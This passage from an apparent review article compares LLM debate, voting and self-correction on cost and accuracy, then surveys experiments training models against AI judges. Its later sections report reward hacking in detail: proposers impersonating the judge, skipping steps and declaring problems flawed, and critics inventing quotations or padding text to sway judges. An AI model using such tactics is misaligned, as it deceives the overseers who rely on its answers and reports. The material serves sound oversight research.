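| Self-correction | (*R* + 1)*a* | (*R* + 1)*q* + *Ra* |
| One critique before a judge | *a* + *k* + *v* | 3*q* + 2*a* + *k* |
| Peer debate | *N*(*R* + 1)*a* | *N*(*R* + 1)*q* + *NR*(*K* + 1)*a* |

If every debater reads every other, *K* + 1 equals *N*, and the last term becomes *N*²*Ra*. Doubling the number of debaters then doubles the tokens written but quadruples the answer tokens read. The critique row has no rebuttals because a single critique did about as well as a full debate in most of Elasky and colleagues' tests. The judge's verdict in that row can be one word, or longer than the answer if the judge reasons first.

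The next table assumes a question of 100 tokens, answers of 300, a critique of 200 and a verdict of 100. It also assumes prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, with no discount for stored text. The last column counts the tokens that must be written one after another. This approximates delay, because models read quickly and several can write at once.

| Method | Written | Read | Cost of 1,000 questions | Written in sequence |
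|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain-of-thought | 300 | 100 | $12.80 | 300 |
| Vote over nine answers | 2,700 | 900 | $115.20 | 300 |
| Self-correction, two rounds | 900 | 900 | $43.20 | 900 |
| One critique before a judge | 600 | 1,100 | $32.80 | 600 |
| Peer debate, three models, two rounds of revision | 2,700 | 6,300 | $158.40 | 900 |

Debate uses 2.5 times as many tokens as the vote, costs 1.4 times as much and keeps the user waiting about three times as long. With ten debaters who all read one another's output, it would generate 9,000 tokens and process 63,000 as input.

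Measured times depend on the hardware. Ferreira and colleagues ran their 23 small models on two graphics cards, and a batch of questions took an average of 20 minutes by debate and 12 by voting. Voting was less than three times as fast because the nine answers had to share two cards, which cannot generate everything at once.

### Ten copies that revise with and without talking

*The Cost of Consensus* most clearly measures how much models gain from reading each other's answers. Ten copies of a small model answered each question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each copy read shortened answers from the other nine before revising. In the condition the paper calls self-correction, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, the copies read solutions to unrelated problems.

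All three conditions ended in a vote among the ten copies. "Self-correction" here therefore means thirty pieces of writing and a vote, which is much more than one model checking its own work. It leaves out only the conversation between the copies.

The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with unusually large numbers, and from the harder technical subjects in MMLU, such as college physics and formal logic. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the total number of tokens read and written per question.

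| Model and task | One answer | Debate | Unrelated solutions | Revising alone | Tokens, debate | Tokens, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
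| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

For Qwen and Ministral, debate scored significantly below the better of the two alternatives. For Llama, the differences could be due to chance. The first row is based on 1,017 problems and the others on 100 each, all run three times.

On GSM-Hard, the Qwen copies wrote almost as many tokens without debate (2,336) as with it (2,428). They read 15,812 tokens with debate and 3,060 without, so reading accounts for 99% of the difference in total tokens. In each debate, ten copies each read the answers of nine peers in two rounds, which makes 180 readings of about 71 tokens each. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, debate cost 1.9 times as much as revising alone, although it used 3.4 times as many tokens.

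Before any revision, at least one of the ten Qwen copies had the right answer on only 39.7% of the GSM-Hard problems, so a vote could not have scored higher. Revision alone brought the vote to 61.0%, an unusually large gain for self-correction. The prompts asked for brief reasoning and the copies wrote only about 80 tokens at a time, so a second pass may have supplied calculations that the first had skipped.

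### Agreement without accuracy

Debate made the copies agree more. On MMLU-Hard, 90.1% of the Qwen copies ended up with their team's most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after revising alone. But at least one copy still had the right answer on only 74.3% of the questions after debate, compared with 87.7% after revising alone.

*The Cost of Consensus* attributes this to conformity. In the last round, 85.5% of the Qwen copies gave their peers' most common answer from the previous round, and on GSM-Hard 73.4% did. Ministral's rates were 80.5% and 26.5%, and Llama's were 70.2% and 58.4%. These figures probably overstate how often copies switched to the majority answer. The paper explains its counting method only for its tests of other teams, where it counts every copy whose answer matches the majority's, even if the copy had held that answer all along.

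The rates at which copies fixed and broke answers are easier to interpret. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen copies in a debate corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of their right ones. The formula for repeated self-correction predicts that a model with those rates will approach 59% accuracy, and the individual copies ended at 59.9%. On GSM-Hard, Ministral copies corrected 10.7% and abandoned 70.0%, for which the formula predicts 13%, and they ended at 14.4%. Since both results were already close to the predicted limits, more rounds of the same debate would not have made either team much more accurate.

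When each Qwen copy read two randomly chosen peers instead of nine, token use on MMLU-Hard fell from 17,401 to 7,854 and accuracy stayed at 60.7%. On GSM-Hard, accuracy was 59.7% with two peers and 58.8% with nine. The two-peer debates still did no better than revising alone, which used even fewer tokens.

In a smaller test of 100 GSM-Hard problems with a larger model, ten copies of Qwen2.5-32B still scored lower with debate (58.6%) than when revising alone (63.0%). Teams that mixed two models usually did worse than teams of the better model. One exception was a team of Llama and Ministral copies, which scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard by debating, while debates among copies of only one of these models scored 39.3% and 20.7%. That was a single run, and the same team did badly on MMLU-Hard.

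### One copy with more room

The study also gave a single copy ten times the usual output limit and told it to work carefully and verify. No model reached the higher limit. The table compares these runs with the ten-copy debates.

| Model and task | One copy, large allowance | Tokens | Ten-copy debate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 43.5% | 630 | 58.8% | 18,240 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 18.7% | 1,543 | 20.7% | 23,816 |
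| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 40.0% | 1,109 | 39.3% | 17,809 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 66.7% | 619 | 60.7% | 17,401 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 70.0% | 1,536 | 62.0% | 28,631 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.7% | 1,408 | 45.0% | 18,723 |

On MMLU-Hard, the single copy beat the debate for all three models while using a small fraction of the tokens. On GSM-Hard, it was 15 points behind the debate for Qwen, and Ministral did worse with the large token allowance than with an ordinary short answer (24.7%). The paper's summary, that one copy with a larger allowance does about as well as a debate or better, doesn't fit the first row. The prompt changed along with the allowance, so the gains may come as much from the instruction to verify as from the extra tokens.

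Limits on output length can also distort the comparison between methods. On MMLU-Hard, the researchers first allowed each copy 350 tokens per turn. Ministral wrote longer answers after reading its peers' answers, and by the last round of debate 82.2% of its answers were cut off before stating a result. Under that limit, debate scored 40.7% and revising alone scored 67.0%. With 1,024 tokens per turn, the gap shrank from 26.3 points to 3.3.

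Debate did help one reasoning model on MMLU-Hard. Ten copies of Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched on, scored 86.0% by voting without any discussion, 87.0% after revising alone and 90.0% after debate. The debate used 21,472 tokens, 14.6 times as many as a single answer, which scored 85.0%. On GSM-Hard, the same model scored 73.0% by voting, 73.6% after revising alone and 72.0% after debate. Each set had only 100 questions, so debate's lead over revising alone on MMLU-Hard amounts to about three questions. The copies changed only 2% to 6% of their answers per round.

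### Twenty-three models against nine independent answers

Ferreira and colleagues matched the number of answers instead and found that debate and voting performed equally well on average. Their breakdown by task shows where debate beat a single answer and how it compared with voting over the same number of answers.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
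| School word problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Short biographies | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% |

Of the four question sets, only the commonsense questions show a statistically significant difference, and it favours voting. The biography scores, which measure the share of checkable claims that were right, are less comparable. Voting doesn't work on biographies, so the researchers pooled the claims from nine independent biographies but only three debated ones. A single bad draft therefore affects the debate score more.

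In the debates, copies changed wrong answers to right ones about twice as often as they changed right answers to wrong ones. But nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams of three different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and stayed within half a percentage point of that over the next three. A system that uses debate can save tokens by stopping after the first exchange.

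Giving the debaters different strengths made little difference either. Eighty teams of three different models averaged 88.4% with debate, and votes over nine samples from the same models averaged 89.4%. Debate was significantly ahead in one of twenty combinations of team type and task, by 2.8 points, which could easily be chance. On some tasks, debate between weak models in mixed teams beat the team's best member by 10 points or more, but voting among the same models did so more often.

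Two technical faults made the methods look different at first. Reasoning models wrote tens of thousands of tokens per turn, and the growing transcripts filled the context window. The models then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In seven-copy debates with Qwen3.5-27B, 93% to 100% of the final answers were empty on three of the tasks. With larger windows, debate's average deficit against voting fell from 1.84 points to 0.06.

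The other fault favoured debate, which led by 3.2 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. But eight of the reasoning models had a limit of 4,096 thinking tokens, and their independent answers often hit it mid-calculation. Debaters were less affected because they could pick up conclusions from their peers. With a limit of 40,960 tokens, voting scored 54.9% and debate 54.3%. Debate then typically used only 0.6 times as many tokens as voting, because copies that had read an answer reached their own sooner. The same number of answers therefore does not always mean the same generation length, and on hard questions debate's answers can be shorter.

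### When reading takes room from reasoning

In the accounting of Nguyen and colleagues, reading and writing share one window, so every message from a peer leaves less room to reason. To predict the effect, they first measure how a single model's accuracy depends on its room *g*. The measurements follow an S-shaped curve,

accuracy = *p* × *g*^κ / (*g*^κ + *g*₀^κ),

where *p* is the accuracy with unlimited room, *g*₀ is the room at which the model reaches half of that, and κ sets how steep the rise is. For Qwen2.5-7B on school word problems, *p* is 87.4%, *g*₀ is 256 tokens and κ is 6.9.

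In the earlier example of a 2,000-token window, five debaters have 700 tokens each, which gives each an accuracy of 87% on the curve. A sixth debater adds a 300-token message, which leaves each debater 400 tokens and lowers their accuracy to 84%. A seventh leaves each 100 tokens, too few to finish a solution, and accuracy falls almost to zero. The vote can't make up for this, because it only amplifies what the individual debaters produce. Extra voters also add less and less. The errors of the Qwen copies had a correlation of about 0.35 on these problems, so even an unlimited number of copies would be equivalent to fewer than three independent votes.

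The theory also says when debate should beat a vote of the same size. Let φ(*g*) be the share of its full accuracy that a model reaches with room *g*, and let Δ be the amount by which reading peers raises that full accuracy. Debate wins only if

Δ × φ(*g* in debate) > *p* × [φ(*g* in voting) − φ(*g* in debate)].

The left side is the gain from reading, and the right side is the loss from having less room. In the example, reading has to raise full accuracy by only a tenth of a point with five debaters, but by about 4 points with six. When the researchers let copies read one peer's answer without reducing their room, Qwen's accuracy fell by 2.0 points on word problems and by 3.8 points on harder exam questions. The accuracy of Falcon3-7B, another small model, rose by 2.3 and 4.1 points, respectively.

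They then compared debate and voting in 980 settings, covering five models, four tasks, seven windows and groups of two to eight. Voting was at least as accurate as debate in 93% of the settings. It was significantly more accurate in 57%, while debate was significantly more accurate in 0.5%.

These counts depend heavily on the windows, which ranged from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens. At 1,200, voting beat debate by 42 points on average, partly because many debaters had only the minimum of 64 tokens left. Across all settings, voting averaged 69.3% and debate averaged 55.0%, but when each debate used the best number of debaters for its window, voting scored 69.4% and debate 67.8%. With Qwen on word problems, the two methods were indistinguishable at windows between 6,000 and 32,000 tokens. Ferreira and colleagues used windows of up to 131,072 tokens, which short answers would never fill, though the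 long chains of thought from reasoning models did.

Self-correction has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the model has to reread its draft. In the smallest window, two rounds of revision lowered accuracy by 1 to 44 points, depending on the model and task. In larger windows, revision raised accuracy by at most 6.7 points, and often not at all.

### One long chain against a debate

Another way to use the tokens is to let one model think for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this with questions that require linking several facts, such as finding a person's birthplace and then the founder of a school there. Only thinking tokens counted towards the budget, not those used for reading or final answers. A single model could use the whole budget, while in the debates two models shared it. The two models answered,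 criticised each other's answers and passed everything to another call that gave the final answer. The table gives averages over four models and two sets of questions.

| Thinking budget | One model | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, close to half of debate's lead comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of questions. A model working alone was ahead from 500 tokens up, but by less than a percentage point at the largest budgets. The averages combine opposite results for different models. On the harder set of questions with 1,000 tokens, a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 40.7% alone and 31.5% with debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.3% alone and 44.4% with debate.

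In this study, splitting a small token budget among several independent answers worked less well than debate. When models answered separately and a judge chose the best answer, they scored 33.3% with 1,000 tokens. With 10,000 tokens, they matched debate at 42.0%.

Tran and Kiela explain the single model's advantage with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If *Y* is the right answer, *C* everything the single model has in view and *M* the messages that models derive from *C*, then

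*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The best possible reader of *C* therefore does at least as well as the best possible reader of *M*. Actual models are far from the best possible reader, though. The same inequality holds for nine sampled answers to one question, which also contain nothing that wasn't in the question or the model, and voting over them still improves accuracy.

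In theory, several models working together can outperform a single model when the single model uses its context badly. To test this, the researchers corrupted the text given to Qwen3-30B. With 30% of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single model was still ahead. With 70% replaced, a chain of models that each handled one step did clearly better. The researchers did not run this test with debate.

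Nguyen and colleagues report the opposite result for long chains. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B up to 8,192 tokens to answer alone and compared their accuracy with that of debates. Debate scored 4.9 and 9.9 points higher on school word problems, and 0.2 and 8.9 points higher on exam questions.

The two studies equalized different things. Tran and Kiela divided a fixed thinking budget among the debaters, so each had less than the single model. In the other study, the single models could have written as much as the debaters but stopped after about 275 tokens on word problems and 535 on exam questions. These models had not been trained to reason at length, unlike most of those in Tran and Kiela's study. The debates in one study also had up to eight debaters, who voted, while those in the other had two, who had no vote.

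The results are therefore compatible. If a model reasons better with more tokens, they should probably go to one chain first, but a model that stops early gains more from several attempts. Nguyen and colleagues found that voting without discussion gave the same advantage over the long chain as debate did.

Even a carefully matched budget usually only caps token use, so the amounts actually used can differ. With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed fewer than 300 when it worked alone and about 500 when a chain of calls divided the task. Tran and Kiela got the Gemini models to think more by asking them to list ambiguities and possible interpretations before answering. With a budget of 5,000 tokens, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the harder set from 41.9% to 45.5%, still below the 47.0% it reached with debate.

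### Debating only the uncertain questions

If most debates change nothing, a system can save tokens by starting one only when the first answers suggest a problem. If the first answers use *F* tokens, the rest of the debate uses *D*, and a share *s* of questions triggers it, the average is *F* + *sD* tokens per question. In the worked case with three models, *F* is 1,200 and *D* is 7,800. If the models disagree on 30% of questions and debate only those, the average falls from 9,000 tokens to 3,540.

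Disagreement between models is a reasonable trigger for a debate, but it misses questions on which every model makes the same mistake. Skipping those questions may lower accuracy only slightly, because a full debate seldom corrected such mistakes in the test by Zhao and colleagues.

Stated confidence is a much worse trigger for debate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, between 78.5% and 95.6% of the first answers to GSM-Hard problems had a stated confidence of exactly 100. Qwen's average confidence was 99.1 when it was right and 97.6 when it was wrong. A rule that started a debate whenever confidence fell below 90 would have missed most of the errors. Debate also made confidence less informative by bringing the averages for right and wrong answers closer together.

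Debates can also be made to use fewer tokens. *The Cost of Consensus* cites S²-MAD, a 2025 method by Zeng and colleagues that filters out repeated content and lets only some of the models take part in each exchange. The method reduced token use by up to 94.5%.

Selective debate uses fewer tokens than debating every question, but that doesn't show debate is the right use of those tokens, since voting can be selective too. In the worked case, sampling six more answers on the disputed 30% of questions brings the average to 1,920 tokens, a little over half of what selective debate uses. Ferreira and colleagues point to several existing rules that stop sampling once the answers agree, with no loss of accuracy. Selective debate would have to beat those rules, and comparing it with debate on every question can't show whether it does.

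None of these four studies compares chain-of-thought, self-correction, consultancy and judged debate on the same tasks at equal length. They measure answer accuracy, and none has a consultant trying to convince a weaker judge. Khan and colleagues gave consultancy and debate the same total word limit, but they measured only the judge's verdicts and did not include self-correction. A full comparison would also need a rule for whose tokens to count. A critic's tokens may cost little compared with an hour of a human judge's time, so a method that generates more text could still cost less overall if it leaves the judge less to read.

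## Training a model against a judge, with and without a critic

Most of the comparisons so far involved models that had never trained on the judge's verdicts. Training can change the results, because a judge that evaluates ordinary answers well can fail once its approval becomes the reward. Suppose a judge seldom questions a step described as "well known". A model that uses the phrase occasionally will sometimes fool the judge. If training rewards approval, the model learns to use the phrase more often, which is a form of reward hacking, and the judge makes more mistakes even though it has not changed.

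### Better answers or more convincing ones

Let *a* be the share of a model's answers that are right, *e* the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of its right answers that the judge rejects. The judge then accepts

*a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

of all answers. Training can increase this by raising *a*, which is what the developer wants, or by raising *e*, which only makes the wrong answers more convincing. A test before training measures *e* at its starting value. Approval can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − *a*, so a model that is usually wrong has the most room for hacking.

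In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school word problems and judge its own answers, then trained it on those verdicts. The model had to answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the correct answers, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge became no more lenient.

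The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges that weren't used in training. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate for them rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma-3-12B's rose from 76% to 92%. Adding more judges of the same kind would therefore have given limited protection.

Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer first did work. It then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt just told it to recompute the solution. But this method depends on the judge's ability to solve the problems itself. The judge could solve about 93% of these problems when it was allowed to reason, far more than the model it was judging. On problems too hard for the judge, the same rule would reject right answers that the judge couldn't find, and those are the problems for which scalable oversight needs a method.

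Some fixed judges are harder to hack. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the judge's stated probabilities closely matched how often answers were right, and the average reward it gave never exceeded the true accuracy of the Qwen3-1.7B model being trained. The runs were short, at 25,600 sampled answers each. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports severe hacking with judges that did not reason. Models trained against reasoning judges also improved according to a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, though a stronger judge can be fooled too. Giving the judge a few known answers may also help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising, but giving the evaluator true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

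### The training loop

With a lone proposer, training repeats four steps:

1. The proposer writes several answers to a question.
2. The judge, who doesn't have the right answer, accepts or rejects each one.
3. Each answer earns a reward equal to the share of the judge's votes in its favour.
4. Training adjusts the model so that answers with higher rewards become more likely.

Training a proposer against a judge without a critic is open consultancy. In debate, the judge also reads a critic's assessment of each answer. If the proposer earns *r*, the critic earns 1 − *r*. The judge stays fixed in both versions.

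A proposer might be asked how a price of 100 changes if it rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. In one answer it explains fluently that the price is back where it began, and in another it says tersely that the price is 4% lower. The judge votes eight times on whether each answer is correct. Without a critic, the wrong answer gets six favorable votes and the right one gets four, so training makes the wrong answer more likely. If a critic points out that the second 20% is taken from 120, the wrong answer might get only one favorable vote, and the right answer would then earn more reward.

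But the critic also earns a reward for attacking the right answer. If it can talk the judge out of all four of those votes, the wrong answer leads again, one vote to none. A critic therefore improves the training only if true objections persuade the judge more than false ones do.

### Early training experiments

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show a gain from training debaters. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to win debates about a hidden story raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no clear change. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' skills also carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o, much better than the consultants' did. However, the researchers assigned each side its answer,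 so the experiment could not show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

Two experiments in 2026 tested that by letting the proposer choose its answer. Wells and colleagues ran one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran the other, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Kenton was also first author of the 2024 study of weak judges, which involved no training.

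Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose in every condition. With this weak judge, debate did better than training the proposer without a critic, but worse than training on the true answers. When Qwen3-30B-A3B itself was the judge, the methods performed similarly.

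The judge's verdicts got worse, though. In the longer version of the debate, they worsened sharply after about 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. When it had two turns, it agreed with the proposer in the first and attacked in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply.

Answers can improve while the judge gets worse, as they did here, because training compares answers to the same question, so a right answer only needs a higher reward than a wrong one. If a judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most right answers, but they still get four times as much reward on average. The curves come from one run per condition, so the ranking of the methods is tentative.

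### A stronger policy and a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the problems on its own. The model being trained initially solved slightly fewer than the judge but soon overtook it. It played both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role, and learned from both. It could reason privately before each turn, and the judge saw only what it wrote afterwards.

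The judge voted eight times on each answer. If six votes were in favour, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded the proposer for matching them. That run shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge. The self-correction training by Kumar and colleagues also relied on known answers.

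To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let *TP* be the number of right answers the judge accepts, *TN* the wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the wrong answers it accepts and *FN* the right answers it rejects. The coefficient is

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and around 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 74 of those and 23 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 76%, which sounds acceptable, but its coefficient is only 0.17. The researchers define reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient during training. The coefficient also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers, so it can be used to detect hacking by either side.

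With a lone proposer, the coefficient fell steadily. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, even though the reward kept rising. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and remained near that level. Training on the true answers raised accuracy to 77.3%. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the lone proposer and the run with true answers, a gain of only 2.1 points.

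Sustained accuracy matters more than the higher peak because a developer with no answer key cannot tell when to stop training. The developer sees only the reward, which was still rising while the accuracy of the proposer trained without a critic fell.

The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they say this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent. They pooled four debate runs and three runs with a lone proposer, and had only one run with true answers. The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower learning may have delayed some of the hacking, so the critic may not fully explain the persistence.

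### What the models learned to do

The lone proposer learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

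With a critic present, the proposer did not learn to impersonate anyone, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Under its standard prompt, the critic was supposed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely later, because agreeing with the proposer lowered its reward. A second prompt, which called for the strongest case against every solution, led to the same behaviour. Some of the critic's objections identified steps that the proposer had skipped. Others quibbled over wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, and these seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

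In a post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that lies, because after training they plan to keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. The comparison holds only if the judge can tell good objections from bad ones.

A further experiment suggests that this judge often failed to accept valid criticism. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic using the true answers. It learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic could evidently recognise errors that it couldn't get the judge to accept, perhaps because the judge changed its verdict too rarely or its votes were too noisy for the critic to learn from.

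To test how much depends on the judge, the researchers weakened it by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge deteriorated fastest with a lone proposer, more slowly with a critic, and most slowly when the proposer could also reply to the critic. With that rebuttal, the final answers were nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Because the setups with and without the rebuttal were both debates, slower learning is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The rebuttal did not improve results when the judge was at full strength.

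The answers improved even though the arguments shown to the weakened judge were often so poor that a human reader would have found them worthless. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question, and the proposer responded with bold type, capital letters and accusations of its own.

Training also overcame prompts that told proposers to give wrong answers. At their peak, these proposers were about as accurate as ordinary ones, because solving the problem was the easier way to earn the judge's approval. The researchers call this a mild test, since a prompt is much easier to override than a tendency the model has learned.

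Two other ideas for protecting the judge failed. Asking it to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered the peak and sped up the decline. When the proposer trained on only a fifth of the problems, its mathematical skill carried over less well to new problems, but its ability to win approval suffered much less. Hacking is hard to prevent partly because a trick that works on the judge tends to work on every question, while a mathematical technique may suit only a few.

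### Why critiques had to be short

In early runs without a length limit, the critic's turns grew until it won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for longer text. They then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on everything except the proposer's solution and the private reasoning, with a penalty that increased the further a text ran over the limit. Training was stable at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate.

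A critic can point out a skipped case or an arithmetic slip in 150 words, but it may not have room to explain why a long argument fails. If it can't make a subtle error clear within the limit, the judge will accept the solution and training will reinforce the error. The researchers think debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

Evidence on how strongly judges prefer length is mixed. Khan and colleagues noticed in 2024 that model judges favoured longer arguments even when these were weaker. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested newer models on 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured the correlation between length and verdict on ordinary pairs of answers, where the longer one may also be better or worse. Five models appear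 in both 2026 studies.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Correlation on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 points | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 points | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 points | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −4 points | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 points | 0.004 |

The middle column is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Three of these judges seem to have no preference about length until someone deliberately pads an answer, and a critic in training will learn that padding helps. A length limit may not be enough, because in the same tests by Soumik, most judges had an even stronger preference for answers with headings and bullet points over the same content in plain prose.

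Rhetorical tricks can sway people too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in a detective story after reading a debate between two models. In most debates, one side used a trick: extra length, jargon, fallacies or an early framing of the case. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. Extra length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

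An alternative to limiting the length of the critic's claim is to check the claim with a program, where that is possible. In *RLAC* (Wu and colleagues, 2026), the critic names one specific test that the answer should fail, such as an input to a program. An outside validator runs the test, and the critic earns a reward only if the answer fails. The critic therefore gains nothing from eloquence, but the method needs a validator that can settle the claim.

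### Why the two experiments disagree about hacking

In both 2026 experiments, debate improved the proposer's answers. The judge became much worse in one and stayed fairly reliable in the other.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Weaker judge | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Harder part of the MATH collection | Harder competition problems |
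| Longest critique | 768 tokens, or about 575 words | 50 to 150 words |
| Last word | The critic | The critic, or the proposer when it could reply |
| Judge during training | Rejected more and more right answers | Stable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the choice of problems. Qwen3 could already solve most of the MATH problems and assess solutions to them, so it had little left to learn about mathematics. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the task artificially harder. Even when a critic has little to gain from finding more errors, it can gain from sounding harsher.

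The word limit is at least as plausible an explanation, because the Gemini critic also came to dominate the game when it had no word limit. The difference between the judges probably matters too. Llama-3.1-8B was far weaker than the model it judged, and the same harsh critiques took hold more slowly when Qwen3 was the judge. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

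### Choosing the best of many samples instead of training

Training runs are expensive and hard to interpret when they fail. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training without changing any model. They sampled many answers and favoured those the judge preferred. Training would shift a model's answers in roughly the same direction.

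For each question they collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. If they rank the *N* solutions from the judge's least favourite (1) to its favourite (*N*) and take the best of *n* random draws, the solution with rank *k* is their choice with probability

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and 10 draws, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. A larger number of draws, *n*, represents more training. Researchers can strengthen the critic separately by favouring the critiques that lower a solution's score most, and so find out which player's training matters.

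Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued, with its reasoning turned off, and Qwen3.6-35B judged. There were only 28 questions, drawn from programming contests (LiveCodeBench), grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The researchers picked questions that Sonnet solved between 5% and 60% of the time.

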